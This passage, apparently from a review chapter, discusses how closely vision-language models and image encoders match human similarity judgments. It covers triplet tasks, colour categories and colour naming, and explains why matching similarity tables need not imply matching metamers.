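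A language model did well on this test, which suggests that much of the similarity structure of common objects can be learned from text. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, found something similar in people. Sixty-three people arranged 100 photographs of scenes by similarity and, in a separate session, arranged captions of the same scenes. The average table for the photographs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average table for the captions. The tables also overlapped significantly in the first session, before anyone had seen both versions.

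A VLM could therefore match people's similarity table for scenes fairly well even if it kept only a short description of each picture. Such a model would have the same representation for any two photographs that fit the same description, including many that people can easily tell apart.

Averaging also makes the agreement look stronger than it is for individuals. When Simkova and colleagues compared one person's table for photographs with one person's table for captions, the average correlation was 0.16. A model that correlates well with the average table may not match any particular person's table.

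### Training VLMs on people's reasons

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to train VLMs towards the 66 human dimensions. For each triplet, they removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the predicted choice. In the example with the dog, the wolf and the car, removing "animal-related" lowers the prediction for the car from 96% to 33%, while removing "metallic" changes nothing, so they treated "animal-related" as the reason for the choice. A language model then wrote a short explanation based on that dimension. They trained the VLMs on about 80,000 triplets with these explanations, mixed with ordinary image tasks.

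The table shows how often the VLMs agreed with people on 453,642 other triplets. Guessing would give 33.3%. Because people often disagree about the same triplet, the best achievable score is about 68.7%.

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

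Training helped all three models, but it raised the largest model's score by less than one percentage point over step-by-step reasoning. Naming the relevant dimension in the prompt didn't help, and it lowered the 4B model's score from 53.4% to 49.0%.

These comparisons don't show that the explanations caused the improvement, because a model trained only on people's choices might have done as well. The test triplets were new, but the 80,000 training triplets probably covered nearly all of the 1,854 objects, so the results provide little evidence of how well the model would do on unfamiliar objects.

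E and colleagues also used RSA to compare the 4B model's activations with brain scans of people viewing photographs, and they report that training increased the correlation. However, their brain maps can show only increases, because they set all decreases to nearly zero before drawing the maps. They describe the decreases as tiny and due to computational noise.

### When people hardly agree with each other

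*Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) asked 115 people which of two pairs of items was more similar in meaning. The items were words, images or a mixture of the two. For each of 12 models, the study checked whether the pair people chose also had the more similar vectors.

The five models that take images (four CLIP and one SigLIP) agreed with people on 52% to 57% of comparisons overall, where guessing would give 50%. Seven text-only models scored 57% to 69%, but they were tested only on the word comparisons, so the gap doesn't show that adding images makes a model less human-like. On image comparisons, the CLIP and SigLIP models scored 58.5% to 63.5%. They did worst on single words, which differ from the captions they were trained on.

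When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed only 52.8% of the time. If that figure is typical, even a model that always chose the more popular answer would match an individual's choice at most about 62% of the time. The models' scores on images may therefore not be far below the highest possible, although some comparisons had more judgments and so a clearer majority.

### Prompted judgments and distances between activations

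Some of these studies prompted a model to judge similarity, while others calculated similarity from its vectors. The two methods can give different results, as they can for detection thresholds, partly because only the judgments depend on the prompt.

Prompting Qwen3-VL-30B to reason before answering raised its agreement with people from 37.1% to 55.4%, with no change to the images or the model's weights. Judged only by its immediate answers, it would have seemed the least human-like of the three models, despite being the largest.

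Rewording a prompt can also have little effect. GPT-4o's ratings of the rocks were mostly low, so Sanders and colleagues wrote a second prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale. The ratings changed, but the two sets correlated at 0.92 and produced nearly identical maps, since this kind of MDS uses only the order of the ratings.

Sanders and colleagues suggest that the VLMs predicted people's classifications better than CLIP because a VLM processes both rocks together, whereas CLIP encodes each rock separately. But the VLMs also differ from CLIP in other ways, including their training. A fairer test would prompt an open VLM for ratings and calculate the distances between its own encoder's vectors for the same rocks. If the ratings matched people's judgments better than the distances did, the improvement would have to come from how the rest of the VLM uses the encoder's vectors.

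Prompted ratings are more comparable to human ratings, because people also rate similarity in answer to a question. Distances between vectors show more directly what information an encoder keeps.

### Colour categories

Colours are useful for testing similarity because researchers can vary them without changing the object. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) applied RSA and unsupervised alignment to the colour judgments of people and GPT models.

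Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared 11 image encoders with COLIBRI, a model of how people name colours, based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI gives every colour a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories, so a dark red can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red". Two colours are similar in COLIBRI if they belong to the same categories to about the same degree.

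The test images showed 330 standard colour samples, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres. For each encoder, Igali and Shamoi correlated the table of distances between vectors with COLIBRI's table. Because colours that share a name also tend to look alike, the researchers then removed the part of the correlation that an ordinary measure of colour difference could explain. Suppose a model's table correlates 0.6 with COLIBRI's and 0.5 with colour difference, and COLIBRI's table correlates 0.7 with colour difference. The remaining correlation is (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.40.

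The table shows five of the encoders, tested on shaded spheres. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Encoder | Correlation with colour categories | After removing colour difference |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, large | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

The two MAE models came closest to the human categories, and the encoders trained with text did not stand out. But Igali and Shamoi cite a 2025 study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi in which CLIP came closest to people's fine-grained judgments of colour similarity. One study used human data on names and the other used human data on similarity, so both results could be right.

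MAE's lead may also come partly from the way COLIBRI works. COLIBRI calculates category membership from hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of an image's red, green and blue pixel values, and MAE is trained to reproduce pixel values. Controlling for perceived colour difference doesn't rule out this explanation.

The correlation for CLIP ViT-B/32 rose from 0.40 with flat patches to 0.56 with spheres of the same colours, whereas MAE's hardly changed. In photographs, the encoders trained with text carried more information about the colour of the main object than about that of the background, while MAE carried about the same amount for both. A test with a single colour per image may therefore favour MAE.

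### Colour names and colour associations

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) asked six open VLMs to name colours. On 111 typical colours, the VLMs' answers matched the names people use 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 samples, they matched the predictions of two models of human colour naming 64% to 83% of the time.

Names are a coarse measure of similarity. The VLM GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue". GLM4.1V may still represent those blues as different colours.

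Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, tested colour associations in 162 contrastive models. In the board game Hues and Cues, players link words to colours on a board of 480. The team asked 325 people to pick colours for a set of 100 words, including "banana", "ruby" and "winter". For each model, they compared each word's vector with the vectors of all 480 colour patches and took the closest patch as the model's answer. They counted an answer as a failure if it fell outside the region expected to contain 95% of people's answers.

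Most models failed more often than people. The models did better on foods, plants and animals than on abstract words and popular culture, and on some concrete words they failed less often than people. For plants, the SigLIP models averaged a failure rate of 3%, against 13% for people. This is possible because people's answers are scattered, and a model that always picks a colour near the middle of the scatter will rarely fail.

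For "apple", people usually chose red, but the models' most common answer was a patch classed as blue, which was also their most common answer for "toad", "rage" and several other words. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that some models chose the same patch for nonsense words and numbers too. The patch's vector may be close to the vectors of many words, in which case the answer for "apple" doesn't show that the models associate apples with blue. The test also measures which colour is associated with a word, so a model could do badly on it and still represent the similarities between colours much as people do.

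### Why matching tables do not imply matching metamers

A similarity table covers only the images in it, and a system usually represents each of those differently. The table therefore provides little evidence about which images the system represents identically.

Suppose we describe each image with two numbers, one for shape and one for texture. Model F outputs only the shape and model G outputs only the texture. In the four photographs from the start of this section, the two numbers happen to be equal: the wolf is (0, 0), the dog (2, 2), the car (9, 9) and the bus (12, 12). Both models output 0, 2, 9 and 12, so both reproduce people's table exactly. RSA gives a correlation of 1, and unsupervised alignment pairs all four objects correctly.

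An image with the wolf's shape and the car's texture is (0, 9). F outputs 0 for this image and G outputs 9, so it is a metamer of the wolf for F and of the car for G. More photographs wouldn't reveal this difference if shape and texture always went together in them.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) proposes a measure that can reveal it. The method makes one model's metamers of a set of images, then measures how similarly another model represents the metamers and the originals. F's metamers could be (0, 9), (2, 0), (9, 12) and (12, 2), which keep the original shapes. G's outputs change from 0, 2, 9 and 12 to 9, 0, 12 and 2, and the correlation between the two lists is almost exactly zero. When people judge a model's metamers, they take the place of G.

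Two systems can also have the same metamers but different similarity tables. For example, cubing one output of the two-receptor eye changes the distances between its responses but not its metamers.

Two models may also agree on one set of photographs but not on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that this depends on how the models were trained. The results also varied with whether the measure emphasised close neighbours or the overall arrangement.

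Results from CLIP suggest that a real encoder can resemble people in its similarity judgments without sharing their invariances. CLIP models matched people's similarity structure for the 1,854 objects more closely than the other networks did, but people could hardly recognise the latest-stage metamers of two CLIP encoders.
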